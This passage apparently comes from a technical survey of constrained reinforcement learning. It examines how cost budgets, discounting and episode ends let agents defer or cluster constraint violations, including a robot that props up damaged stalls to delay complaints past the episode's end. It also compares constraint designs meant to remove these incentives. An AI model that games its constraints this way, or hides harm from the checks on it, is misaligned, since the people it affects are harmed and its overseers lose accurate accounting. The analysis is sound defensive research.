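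A researcher who plots violations only for agents with budget left could easily take the rising curve as evidence that agents save up their violations for the end, while one who plots all violations from the same logs could conclude that the deadline has no effect. To see what the agents are doing, researchers need both the number of violations at each step and the number of agents that still had enough budget left for one.

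An expiring permit can cause a real cluster at the end of an episode, depending on which opportunities arise. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* gives the recursion for any known distribution, in which the value of waiting is the average of the larger of the next offer and the value of waiting beyond it. Suppose that each step has a 1 per cent chance of an urgent medical delivery, for which a crossing is worth 1, and that a crossing is otherwise worth 0.1. With one more step to go, waiting is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, slightly more than an ordinary crossing, and with more steps to go it is worth more. The robot therefore saves its permit for an emergency. In 91 per cent of episodes it reaches the last step with the permit unused and crosses then, usually to save a few seconds.

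### Why the permit has to belong to one episode

The threshold falls because the robot may cross once in each shift and loses that crossing if it doesn't use it. The standard CMDP constraint, by contrast, limits only the average cost.

Suppose the operator allows one crossing per shift on average. The Lagrangian subtracts a fixed penalty λ for every crossing, so the robot should cross whenever x is greater than λ. Over ten steps it crosses 10(1−λ) times on average, so λ = 0.9 meets the limit exactly. The robot then has a 10 per cent probability of crossing at every step, from the first to the last, regardless of how often it has already crossed.

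The robot can keep the same threshold all day, crossing only when it would save more than 0.9, because forgoing a crossing in one shift lowers the average number of crossings and makes room for one in another shift. It saves 0.95 per shift on average, compared with 0.861 for a robot with one permit per shift. However, it never crosses in 35 per cent of shifts and crosses at least twice in 26 per cent.

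With a cap on each shift, the robot gives up its permit when it crosses. The permit's value starts at 0.85 and falls to zero if the robot keeps waiting, so the robot gives up less by crossing later. Once it has used the permit, it can't cross again, however large the gain. A limit on expected cost doesn't give the agent this reason to relax near the end, provided reward and cost share a discount factor. The agent can still exploit consequences that arrive too late to be counted, because the average leaves those out too.

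Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, study a cap on the cost of each episode and give examples where it is the natural rule, such as a robot whose task stops when its energy runs out. They also show that the best action can depend on whether the limit applies to each episode or to expected cost. In one example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can take a safe action, which costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5, or a gamble, which costs 0 or 1 with equal chance and leads to a reward of 0.8. A limit on expected cost allows the gamble, which costs 0.5 on average and earns more. But if going over budget ends the episode, the agent receives the gamble's reward only half the time, so the gamble is worth 0.4 and the safe action is better.

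Their solution makes the policy depend on the state and the remaining budget, and computes values backwards from the last step for every budget the agent might have left. The permit recursion is a small case of this. Chen and colleagues also describe a third rule, in which all episodes share a single budget and the agent earns nothing more once it is spent. A permit would then keep its value from one episode to the next and lose it only as the last episode runs out.

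Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, also argue that in tasks with a budget the agent's input must include its remaining budget and remaining time. That is correct when the cap applies to each episode. But their formal problem limits expected cost and uses a single λ for the whole episode. Under such a limit, the best choice may depend on the time left, but it need not depend on the cost already incurred.

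These differences suggest a way to identify the cause in a given task. If the operator keeps recording costs for ten steps after the episode ends and charges them to the agent, the market shortcuts disappear but permit use doesn't change. If the operator replaces the cap on each episode with a limit on the average, the permit's falling threshold disappears but the market shortcuts remain.

### The horizon effect in computer chess

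Chess programs had a related problem. A program can't search most positions to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and scores the position reached. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, used the name "horizon effect" for the errors that arise when the rule for stopping the search interacts with the scoring.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) works through a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves ahead and then checks only for captures. If the bishop retreats immediately, a black pawn advances and traps it, and the search detects the loss. The program then considers a pawn push that attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which ends the three half-moves. No capture wins the bishop yet, so the program counts only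 the pawn as lost.

One move later the threat is within the program's search depth again, and Berliner expects the program to give up a rook for a bishop to put it off again. He had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a large lead into a hopeless position.

An agent can use the same tactic within an episode if it can delay the consequences of its actions. Suppose the robot can prop up a damaged stall, at a penalty of 0.5, which delays the complaint by ten steps. A shortcut taken from step 80 to step 89 now gains 1, loses 0.5 for the cover-up and leads to no complaint before the episode ends. This doubles the window in which shortcuts are worthwhile from ten steps to twenty, and the stallholders are no better off.

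Berliner also describes a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White can promote a pawn without losing much by first bringing up a bishop, but this takes more moves than the program searches. The program instead pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. Similarly, an agent can accept a small gain before an episode ends because a larger one would come only after the end.

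The robot's episode has a fixed end, whereas a chess program's horizon moves forward with every move. The loss that the chess program pushed out of sight therefore returns and counts against it in the same game. When the robot damages a stall at step 95, the complaint arrives after the episode ends and never enters its score. The chess program makes a mistake by the standard of its own goal, while the robot finds the best policy for an objective that omits late complaints. Better planning will not correct this, and will make the robot more reliable at exploiting the last ten steps, when complaints come too late to count.

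A moving horizon can spread violations across the whole episode. If the robot replanned at every step and considered only that step and the next nine, the complaint would always come just after the steps it considered. The robot would then take the shortcut at all 100 steps, not only the last ten.

Even in chess, looking further ahead only partly solves the problem. Some programs of the time extended their preferred line by another two half-moves, which exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not those that take two or more. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough, and proposed applying the same rules in the final check as in the main search. Lengthening an episode has a similar weakness, because the ten profitable steps move to the new end.

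Berliner's examples include nothing like the expiring permit. The robot that crosses at step 10 overlooks nothing, and the crossing counts the same against it as it would have at step 1. It accepts a smaller gain because its permit really will be worthless a moment later.

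## When an agent carries out a plan to violate later

An incentive to wait doesn't always lead to late violations, because agents with the same objective can act on that incentive differently. One example is the earlier endless task with γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95, where each violation brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the discounted budget is 1.

An agent that plans once, at step 0, and keeps to its plan waits until step 58 to start violating the constraint and commits about 942 violations in the first 1,000 steps. An agent limited to a stationary policy violates the constraint at a constant rate and commits about 50 violations over the same steps.

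Suppose the agent replans at every step, each time with a fresh budget of 1 and with discounting that starts from the current step. At step 0 it chooses the waiting plan, so it abstains. At step 1 it faces the same problem and chooses the same plan, counted from step 1. It always intends to start violating 58 steps later and never does. It earns nothing, which is less than it would have earned from a single violation at step 0.

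A much larger budget doesn't change this. With a budget of 19, the agent could violate 95 per cent of the time. But violating at every step from the next one onwards uses exactly 19, so its best plan is to wait one step and then start. It makes the same plan again at every step, so it never violates.

The violations return when the agent replans less often. If it replans with a fresh budget every 100 steps and follows each plan until the next, it violates the constraint for about the last 41 steps of each stretch, or about 416 times in 1,000 steps. Discounted to step 0, these violations sum to about 0.89, which is still within the original budget.

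If the discount factors are swapped, constant replanning makes the agent far more dangerous. The best plan is to violate once, immediately, and never again. An agent that makes this plan again at every step violates at every step, so its discounted cost is 100 against a budget of 1. The table gives the violations in the first 1,000 steps.

| Agent | γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.95 | γ_r = 0.95, γ_c = 0.99 |
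|---|---|---|
| Plans once and keeps to the plan | 942 | 1 |
| Follows the best stationary policy | 50 | 10 |
| Replans at every step with a fresh budget | 0 | 1,000 |

### The procrastinator's problem

Silviu Pitis's *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* describes a case similar to the swapped case. At each step, an agent chooses between play, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever. But an agent that replans at every step always plays, which is worth only 1.

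Pitis proves that choosing better weights for the two objectives can't fix this. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no fixed weighting can both satisfy a set of standard axioms of rational choice and make the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The weights have to depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, and the agent starts to work.

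For the robot at the pedestrian square, this means carrying forward the penalty weight on violations from one step to the next. Under the timing rule, the weight falls from 10.9 at step 0 to 1 at step 58. If the robot replans at every step but keeps the current weight, it follows the original plan, including its 942 violations. If it resets the weight to 10.9 at every step, it never crosses, because the penalty always outweighs the gain.

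Consistency thus keeps the agent pursuing the objective it had at step 0, which helps pedestrians only if that objective protects them. Pitis worries instead that a fully consistent agent lets its preferences at the first step determine all its later choices. One compromise Pitis proposes is to reset the weights every N steps, as the robot with a fresh budget every 100 steps does. Another is to let old weights fade gradually. In the work-and-play example, an agent that resets its weights plays once every N steps, while one whose weights fade slowly enough plays once and then works forever.

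### How a constraint breaks Bellman's principle

Planning in ordinary Markov decision processes relies on Bellman's principle that, whatever state an optimal policy reaches, the rest of the policy is optimal for the problem that starts there. This is why backward induction works, and why an agent that replans perfectly loses nothing by replanning. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a limit on expected cost can make the principle fail, even when the problem has only one optimal policy.

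Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). A process starts in state x. With probability one half, it moves into a group of states that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, the only state where the agent has a choice. Action a leads to a reward of $10 a step, while action b leads to $20 a step but with 10 per cent of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent.

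When the agent plans from x, action b would bring the expected share to 15 per cent, the average of 20 and 10, so the agent must plan to take a. But if it reaches y and solves the same problem again from there, b brings the share to only 10 per cent and looks acceptable, so the agent switches to b.

Chong and colleagues preserve a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit. The original policy remains optimal at y if the agent accounts for what the other branch uses up. That branch is equally likely and exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points, so the limit at y falls from 12.5 to 5 per cent, which rules out b. The same reasoning applies to the waiting plan. From step 59 on, the plan is optimal for a budget of about 20.6, measured at that step, but not for a fresh budget of 1. Haviv's example depends on chance, whereas the only random event in the waiting plan is one coin toss,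 and discounting alone is enough to change the budget.

#### Objections and remedies

Chong and colleagues admit that Haviv would probably not have been satisfied. An agent at y knows that it has escaped the bad branch, yet it still may not choose b because of what would have happened there. They also give an example in which the adjusted limit is too loose. A person must keep the expected share of time spent broke to at most 30 per cent, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because such a rare event hardly affects the average and the constraint therefore barely restrains the person after a win.

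Haviv proposed requiring every run to meet the limit. This prevents the lottery winner from squandering the money, but in his original example it leaves no permissible policy, because half of all runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose applying limits only to outcomes that the agent's decision can affect. Action b is then right from both x and y, so the agent is consistent, but the expected share of time in bad states is 15 per cent, which breaks the operator's original limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead uses a "risk-to-go" that yields a consistent policy, and tests it on Haviv's example.

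Replanning can also do worse than a plan the agent could have kept. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study a rover that chooses between two tunnels with an expected cost limit of 5. If it heads for tunnel A, its sensor reports rocks half the time. Driving on costs 8 after a report of rocks and 2 otherwise, so the average is exactly 5. This plan earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10. A rover that heads for A and replans after a report of rocks turns to B, because the cost of 8 exceeds its limit. Turning to B at that point is worse than choosing it at the start.

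In their test of this example, the planner that kept its plan earned a reward of 12.00 and overspent its budget in 51 per cent of runs. The version that replanned earned 6.12 and never overspent. Across the six benchmark tasks, replanning lowered the reward in five. It also reduced the share of runs that overspent in all but a small rock-sampling task, where the share rose from 51 to 78 per cent.

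This replanner kept track of what it had spent instead of starting with a fresh budget each time. Tracking makes the robot at the square consistent because its task involves no chance events, but it isn't enough for the rover, whose plan relies on low-cost runs to offset high-cost ones. Ho and colleagues therefore also require the expected future cost, given what the agent has observed, to fit the remaining budget at every point. This makes the rover consistent, but it doesn't stop the robot from waiting, because of how the remaining budget grows.

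### A remaining budget that earns interest

Planning with a remaining budget predates its use in reinforcement learning. Piunovskiy and Mao's *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000) used dynamic programming to construct optimal policies for constrained problems. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a wrapper around a training environment. The wrapper adds the remaining budget to the agent's input and replaces its reward with a large penalty once the budget is exceeded, and it works with almost any learning algorithm.

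The wrapper starts from the budget d and subtracts each cost at its discounted weight. After t steps this leaves

d − Σ γ_c^m c_m, summed over the steps m before t.

This amount is in step-0 units. Dividing it by γ_c^t converts it into units of cost at the current step, and the result is the tracked budget z_t. It starts at z_0 = d and follows the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c.

At every step where the agent incurs no cost, the budget is divided by γ_c. With γ_c = 0.95, it grows by about 5.3 per cent a step, so a budget of 1 becomes 19.6 after 58 steps and 20.6 after 59.

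Violating at every step forever uses a budget of 20, measured from the step at which the violations begin. An agent with 20 left that violates once has 19, and dividing by the discount factor of 0.95 to measure from the next step gives 20 again, so it can keep violating indefinitely. The waiting policy therefore has the agent wait until its budget has grown to 20. Without the coin toss, an agent that began violating at step 58 would start with just under 20. Its budget would shrink, slowly at first, and run out after about 75 violations.

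Cutting the budget tenfold delays the first violation by only 45 steps, because at this rate the savings account grows tenfold in that time.

An unused violation budget grows over time, which leaves room for violations late in the episode. The agent gains from waiting only if the reward's discount weight shrinks more slowly than the budget grows.

Sootla and colleagues designed their method to keep every run within budget, which is stricter than limiting the average. This requirement rules out the coin toss at step 58, because a run in which the robot crosses at that step and every later one goes over budget, with a cost of 1.021. But the robot can start crossing at step 59, at a cost of 0.970, and commit 941 violations in the first 1,000 steps while staying within budget in every run.

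The agent can also use the tracked budget to tell how many steps have passed, because z_t equals 1/0.95^t until the robot crosses the square. "Cross once z reaches 20" is therefore a stationary policy in the enlarged state. An agent that could previously violate only at a constant rate can now carry out the waiting plan, and an agent that replans at every step with z as its budget will keep to that plan.

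#### What the experiments cover

The experiments in *Sauté RL* could not have revealed this behaviour, because Sootla and colleagues set the method's cost discount factor to 1 throughout, so an unused budget stays constant. They also rescale the budget to start at 1 and state that it always lies between 0 and 1, which is true only without discounting and while the agent stays within budget. At γ_c = 0.95, the rescaled budget would reach about 2 × 10²² after 1,000 steps without violations, which is a difficult input for a neural network. Numerical problems might well stop a trained agent from carrying out the plan that is optimal in theory.

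The experiments show that trained agents respond to their remaining budget. Policies trained with a budget of 60 on a simulated double pendulum performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the input but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Removing this input made little difference on a single pendulum. They attribute this to the test runs all starting near the same position, which made the remaining budget at any given moment similar across runs. An agent may therefore behave as though it tracks its remaining budget without receiving it as input.

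*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the method from control tasks to language models. The extended version tracks the remaining budget while the model generates text, without retraining the model.

### What deliberate late violation requires

To violate a constraint late on purpose, an agent needs a way to tell when to do so. A clock or a growing budget is enough. A visible trace of its own past behaviour can also help, even if it doesn't record time.

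*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* contains the basic idea. Its agent must eventually take a costly action but gains by delaying it. Savas and colleagues show that a stationary policy can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost. In their example, the policy takes the costly action with a tiny probability at each step, so the delay is random but long.

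Suppose the robot has no clock and no record of its budget, but its first crossing leaves a gate open and it can see the gate. It could cross with probability 0.0026 at each step while the gate is closed, then cross at every step once it is open. This policy meets the discounted budget of 1 on average. It earns about 20.8, compared with 5 for crossing at a constant rate, and leads to about 647 violations in the first 1,000 steps.

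The agent also has to keep to its plan, or replan in a way that leads back to it. An agent that gets a fresh budget at every step never starts the waiting plan, but an operator who relies on that protection could lose it by making a seemingly harmless change, such as replanning less often to save computing time. The incentive to violate later exists even before the change, but the operator can't detect it from a log with no violations.

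Finally, the agent has to find the plan, which may be easier than its length suggests. In the one-state example, a learner doesn't have to find the whole plan at once, because each violation affects the penalised reward separately. With a penalty weight of 10.9, a single violation at step 200 adds 0.134 in discounted reward and subtracts a penalty of about 0.0004. A time-aware learner that tries this even occasionally has an incentive to do it more often, and the same holds for every other late step.

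The multiplier λ does not have to be accurate for this to happen, either. With λ = 5, the agent starts violating the constraint at step 40, exceeds its discounted budget and commits 960 violations in the first 1,000 steps. With λ = 20, it starts at step 73, uses less than half of the budget and commits 927. The update rule for λ would correct either error, but the correction would shift the start by fewer than 20 steps and hardly change the number of violations.

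## Which forms of constraint remove the incentive to wait

Adjusting λ does little to prevent late violations when the constraint itself penalizes them lightly, so the operator has to change the constraint. Most alternatives correct one or two of the three mismatches (unequal discount factors, discounted harm, and consequences that arrive after the episode), and each has a drawback.

### Equal discount factors

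The smallest change is to use one discount factor for both sums:

E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d, with the same γ for reward.

Using the same discount factor for rewards and violations removes the gain from waiting, but the constraint still gives later harm less weight. In the earlier example with both factors at 0.99, one violation at the start of a run counted as much as 542 at the end.

The operator also has to decide which discount factor to change. Raising γ_c from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the cost estimates noisier during training. Lowering γ_r from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the effective horizon for reward from 100 steps to 20, so the robot may neglect deliveries that take longer.

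### Totals and averages without discounting

An undiscounted limit on an episode of T steps is

E[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1} ] ≤ B.

Every violation now uses one unit of budget, whenever it happens. With a budget of 10, the agent can commit 10 violations per episode on average, and waiting does not let it commit hundreds.

Designers often keep discounting the reward, though. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) defines the problem with a cost discount factor of 1 and a lower reward discount factor, γ_r, so the agent prefers to violate early. With γ_r = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per violation, ten violations at the start of a 1,000-step episode earn a discounted total of 9.56, while ten at the end earn about 0.0005. If γ_r is also 1, the agent has no preference about timing, which matters less here because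 the number of violations is the same either way.

The end of the episode remains a problem because the sum leaves out complaints that arrive after step T−1. In the market example, both discount factors were already 1, and the robot still took its ten shortcuts.

For a task that never ends, the operator can limit the long-run average, which is the limit of

(1/T) E[ c_0 + … + c_{T−1} ]

as T grows. Late complaints still count, and there is no deadline at which a budget expires. However, any finite number of violations adds nothing to this average. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies for a finite task always have a long-run average cost of 0, so methods built on the average can't keep them within a budget.

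Combining a constraint on the long-run average with discounted reward gives the agent a reason to postpone obeying. Suppose the average may not exceed 0.05 and γ_r is 0.99. An agent that violates at each of the first 1,000 steps and then stops for good meets the limit and earns 99.996 of a possible 100. Stopping later would always earn slightly more, but never stopping would break the limit, so there is no best policy. Averaging the reward as well removes this incentive, because a finite stretch of violations then changes neither average, though the constraint still permits a thousand violations in a row.

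### A limit at every step

A limit on each step leaves the agent nothing to move from one step to another. Wachi and colleagues list a strict form and an average form:

P( c_t ≤ ξ_t ) = 1 for every t, or E[ c_t ] ≤ ξ_t for every t.

The threshold ξ_t can stay fixed or follow a schedule, like a speed limit that changes along a route.

In the endless one-state example, setting the average form to 0.05 at every step leaves the agent with the constant-rate policy, because it can no longer save permission for later. It can't do so even for a good purpose. For example, a robot that may cross with probability 0.05 at every step can't skip unimportant crossings to guarantee that it can cross for an urgent medical delivery.

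The strict form can make the whole task impossible. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count only the amount by which each step exceeds its threshold, so a quiet step can't offset a dangerous one. They then work out which states an agent must avoid if it is never to exceed the threshold. Start with U_H, the set of unsafe states. Working backwards,

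U_h = U_{h+1} together with every state in which all actions have some chance of leading to U_{h+1}.

A policy that satisfies the constraint exists only if the starting state is outside U_1. Suppose an icy ramp leads down to the pedestrian square, and once the robot is on the ramp it can't reduce its chance of sliding into the square below 1 per cent. The ramp is then in U_1. If the robot has to leave the depot and the ramp is the only exit, the depot is in U_1 too, and no policy that starts there satisfies the constraint. An expected-cost budget of 0.01 would allow the trip.

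An agent that doesn't know the map can't avoid violations while learning it. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues first treats unfamiliar actions as safe, then corrects its estimates from experience. They prove that its total violation eventually grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. In states where it estimates that no action is fully safe, the algorithm takes the action with the highest reward, regardless of risk. A robot already on the ramp would therefore treat a 1 per cent risk of sliding the same as a 50 per cent risk.

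Step-wise limits don't solve the end-of-episode problem either. The backward calculation starts at step H, so a robot that drives onto the ramp at step H is still in a permitted state, although it may slide a moment later.

### A cap that holds at every moment

McMahan and Zhu study a limit on the running total in every single run:

P( c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every k up to H ) = 1.

They call this an anytime constraint. Their motivating example is a car, which can't drive on fuel it expects to have on average or will buy later. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, and the constraint rules out running dry and refuelling afterwards. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at every moment is the same as checking it at the end. For the robot at the square, an anytime constraint is therefore a hard cap on crossings per episode.

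Under such a cap, late violations count as much as early ones, and the agent can't offset a bad run with a good one. But the cap doesn't spread violations out. The expiring permit was a cap of this kind, and its threshold fell to zero by the last step.

The incentive to wait also depends on what happens when the agent exceeds its budget. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the episode ends. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it has already collected, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions. Ending the episode also deters the agent less when fewer steps remain. If the agent also keeps the reward from the step that exceeds the budget, it loses nothing by exceeding the budget at the last step.

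#### How hard the cap is to compute

Linear programming can solve the standard problem with a limit on expected cost, but finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. McMahan and Zhu prove this even for one state and two actions, by showing that the knapsack problem is a special case. Each step offers an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the budget is the capacity of the bag. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard.

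The difficulty comes from the number of totals that can arise. Their exact method adds the running total to the agent's state, lists the totals the agent can reach without risking an overrun, and solves the resulting unconstrained problem. If costs have arbitrary decimals, the list can double in length at every step. Crossings come in whole units, so a budget of 10 allows only 11 totals, from 0 to 10, and the robot's problem is easy. In general, the method runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

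In their tests with random costs between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. An approximation that rounds the costs, and may exceed the budget by 10 per cent, took two seconds for 100 steps. An operator who can't accept any overrun can run the same approximation with a slightly smaller budget. Even a tiny cut in the budget can sharply lower the best achievable reward, but in these tests the loss was small.

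### Charging for what the agent leaves behind

The direct remedy for consequences that arrive too late is to put them into the last step. The operator can add a final charge F that depends on the state in which the episode ends,

E[ c_0 + … + c_{T−1} + F(s_T) ] ≤ B,

or require the final state to belong to a safe set.

In the market example, the operator could subtract a charge at the end for every complaint that has not yet arrived. Each shortcut gains only 1, so any charge above 1 makes all ten late shortcuts unprofitable, even if it is an inaccurate estimate, while a charge of 0.9 stops none of them. The operator must also be able to recognise the damage. If the charge covers only stalls that look broken at closing time, propping them up may lose less reward than leaving them alone.

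A final charge doesn't correct the other two mismatches, and discounting can make it negligible. At γ_c = 0.99, a charge of 3 at step 1,000 counts as only 0.00013 against a discounted budget.

Wachi and colleagues mention a related requirement from Moldovan and Abbeel, that the agent must always be able to return to its initial safe state. This forbids irreversible acts at every step, including the last, but it doesn't prevent harm after which the agent can still return, such as damage to a stall.

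### Ending episodes at random

An operator can also make the end of an episode unpredictable by giving every step the same chance of being the last. With a 1 per cent chance, episodes last 100 steps on average. A complaint due in ten steps arrives with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Each shortcut therefore gains 1 and loses 2.71 on average, so the robot that took ten shortcuts before a known end at step 100 now takes none.

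Random stopping is a form of discounting. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the expected undiscounted cost up to the stop equals the discounted cost. The market example's threshold of 0.896 therefore also applies to the chance of continuing, and below it shortcuts are worth taking at every step.

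Random stopping gives reward and cost the same weight, so it creates no preference about timing as long as both count only up to the stop. Suppose the budget instead allows ten planned violations over 1,000 scheduled steps and counts them all even if the episode ends early. With a 0.99 chance of continuing at each step, a violation at step t earns 0.99^t on average but always uses one unit of the budget, so the agent puts all ten at the start. Discounting only the reward on top of random stopping has a similar effect. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the reward's effective factor to about 0.98, while the cost's stays at 0.99.

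A plain count of violations can also distinguish between policies that tie under random stopping. An agent trained with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step and a budget of one violation may learn the policy that delays its violations, since few training episodes last long enough for them to begin. If it then runs for a full shift of 1,000 steps, it commits all 542 violations.

Milosevic and colleagues go further and make the chance of stopping depend on the agent's behaviour. In their method, a violation reduces both the current reward and the weight of all future reward. In an endless task, the future is always worth about the same, so this deterrent stays constant. In an episode of fixed length, it weakens towards the end because the agent has less future reward to lose. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, or 2 if it violates, and each violation multiplies its current and future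 reward by 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end, it never violates. In an undiscounted episode with a known end, it violates at each of the last six steps. Their theory avoids this problem by assuming an endless task.

### Spreading a budget over the remaining time

Two schemes from 2026 recalculate the allowance at every step, both starting from the unspent budget divided by the number of steps left.

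Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train an agent on recorded data so that it can work with any discounted budget. Their basic update for a predictable environment divides what remains by γ after each step, so an unused budget grows just as in Sauté RL. Real tasks have a fixed length H and usually an undiscounted budget B. When they run the trained agent, they therefore replace the update with a rule they credit to Chemingui and colleagues. If the agent has spent C_t so far, its discounted budget at step t is

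δ_t = (B − C_t)/(H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t))/(1 − γ).

The first fraction is the budget per remaining step, and the second is the total discounted cost of incurring one unit at every remaining step. Together they give the discounted cost of using the rest of the budget evenly over those steps.

Tomashevskiy uses the budget per remaining step directly, as a threshold for a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The threshold is

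τ_t = (B − C_t)/(T − t),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a factor of at most 1 that tightens the limit in dense or changing traffic. If an action would cost more than τ_t, the shield substitutes a safer one, which the theory assumes is always available.

The table gives both allowances for a budget of 10 over 100 steps, with γ = 0.99, if the agent has not yet used any of the budget.

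| Step | Threshold τ_t | Discounted budget δ_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6.34 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 7.90 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 9.10 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 9.56 |

At step 90, δ_t equals the discounted cost of violating at all ten remaining steps. A policy can still delay its violations, but delaying no longer allows more of them. Without the recalculation, a discounted budget of 6.34 would have allowed six violations at the start of the episode or fifteen at the end.

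However, the rule doesn't force the agent to spread out its violations. Brahmanage and Kumar permit an action if the lowest discounted cost that can follow from it fits within δ_t. In the one-state task, each violation has a cost of 1, so the agent may commit nine in a row from step 0. It then has one unit of budget left, whose discounted value is less than 1 until the final step, so the rule allows the tenth violation only at that step.

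The threshold is meant to spread the budget evenly, but it pushes all-or-nothing costs to the end of the episode, even if the agent would otherwise have crossed earlier. If each crossing costs 1, the shield blocks every crossing until τ_t reaches 1, with about ten steps left, and then allows one at every step. Costs that come in small amounts don't have this problem, since an agent can incur 0.1 at every step.

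Tomashevskiy describes the shield as becoming stricter as the agent uses up its budget. But if every action stays within the threshold, the agent never uses more than an even share of the remaining budget, so the budget per remaining step stays level or rises. This amount falls only when an action costs more than the shield predicted or no safe substitute exists.

Neither set of experiments tests the timing of violations. Tomashevskiy's shield cut the average collision rate in four simulated driving tasks to 0.007, from 0.082 for the same driving policy without a shield. Showing that the budget rule contributed to this drop would require a comparison with a fixed threshold. Brahmanage and Kumar's agents kept their average cost within the limit in all 38 benchmark tasks. On one task the average was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone far over.

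### The constraints compared

| Constraint | Corrects unequal discounting of reward and cost? | Counts harm as people do? | Covers harm after the episode? | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal discount factors | Yes | No | No | Early and late violations tie, but differ in number |
| Undiscounted episode total | Only if reward is undiscounted too | Yes, on average | No | Needs a finite episode |
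| Long-run average | Only if reward is averaged too | Only as a rate over endless time | Yes, if the task never ends | Allows any finite burst |
| Limit at every step | Yes | Yes | No | No saving for urgent cases; may be impossible to meet |
| Anytime cap | Only if reward is undiscounted too | Yes, in every run | No | Hard to compute; unused budget expires |
| Final charge or safe final state | No | No | Yes, if the operator can detect it | Needs an estimate of later harm |
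| Random stopping | Yes, if both count up to the stop | Only if people also count up to the stop | No, but late steps are no longer special | Same effects as discounting |
| Recalculated discounted budget | Yes, if the trained agent used equal factors | Yes, up to the budget | No | Still allows clusters |
| Threshold from budget per remaining step | Mostly, since it limits each step | Yes, up to the budget | No | Pushes all-or-nothing costs to the end |

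## What safe reinforcement learning programs optimise, and tests of discounted cost

The results so far assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum from the first step of the episode. Most training programs leave out one of the weights in that sum, so they optimise something slightly different. Researchers also often train agents on discounted cost and then judge them on an undiscounted total.

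### The factor that programs leave out

Policy-gradient programs run the current policy, estimate how much reward follows each action, and make the more rewarding actions more likely. To increase the discounted sum Σ γ^t r_t, the update should add up the following term over all steps t of an episode:

γ^t ψ(s_t, a_t) Q_γ(s_t, a_t).

Here ψ(s_t, a_t) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. Q_γ(s_t, a_t) is the expected reward from step t onwards, discounted from step t, so a reward k steps after the action has weight γ^k. The outer factor γ^t shrinks the whole term more the later the action comes in the episode. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 changes the policy 0.0066 times as much as the same action with the same consequences at step 0.

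*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library, including the widely used PPO, TRPO and SAC. All eight implementations omit the outer factor, and only one of the eight corresponding papers acknowledged this. An October 2026 revision of the review corrects some of the mathematics but keeps the main result.

The shortened update need not follow the slope of any fixed score. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, each with its own parameter, and earns 1 only if it gets both right. If the update followed the slope of some score, a small change in the first parameter would alter the push on the second exactly as much as the same change in the second would alter the push on the first. These effects differ because the push on the first decision contains a factor γ, since the reward comes one step later, while the push on the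 second doesn't. The outer factor, which the shortened update omits, would have multiplied the second push by γ and made the effects equal. So for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which the program doesn't exactly maximise any fixed score.

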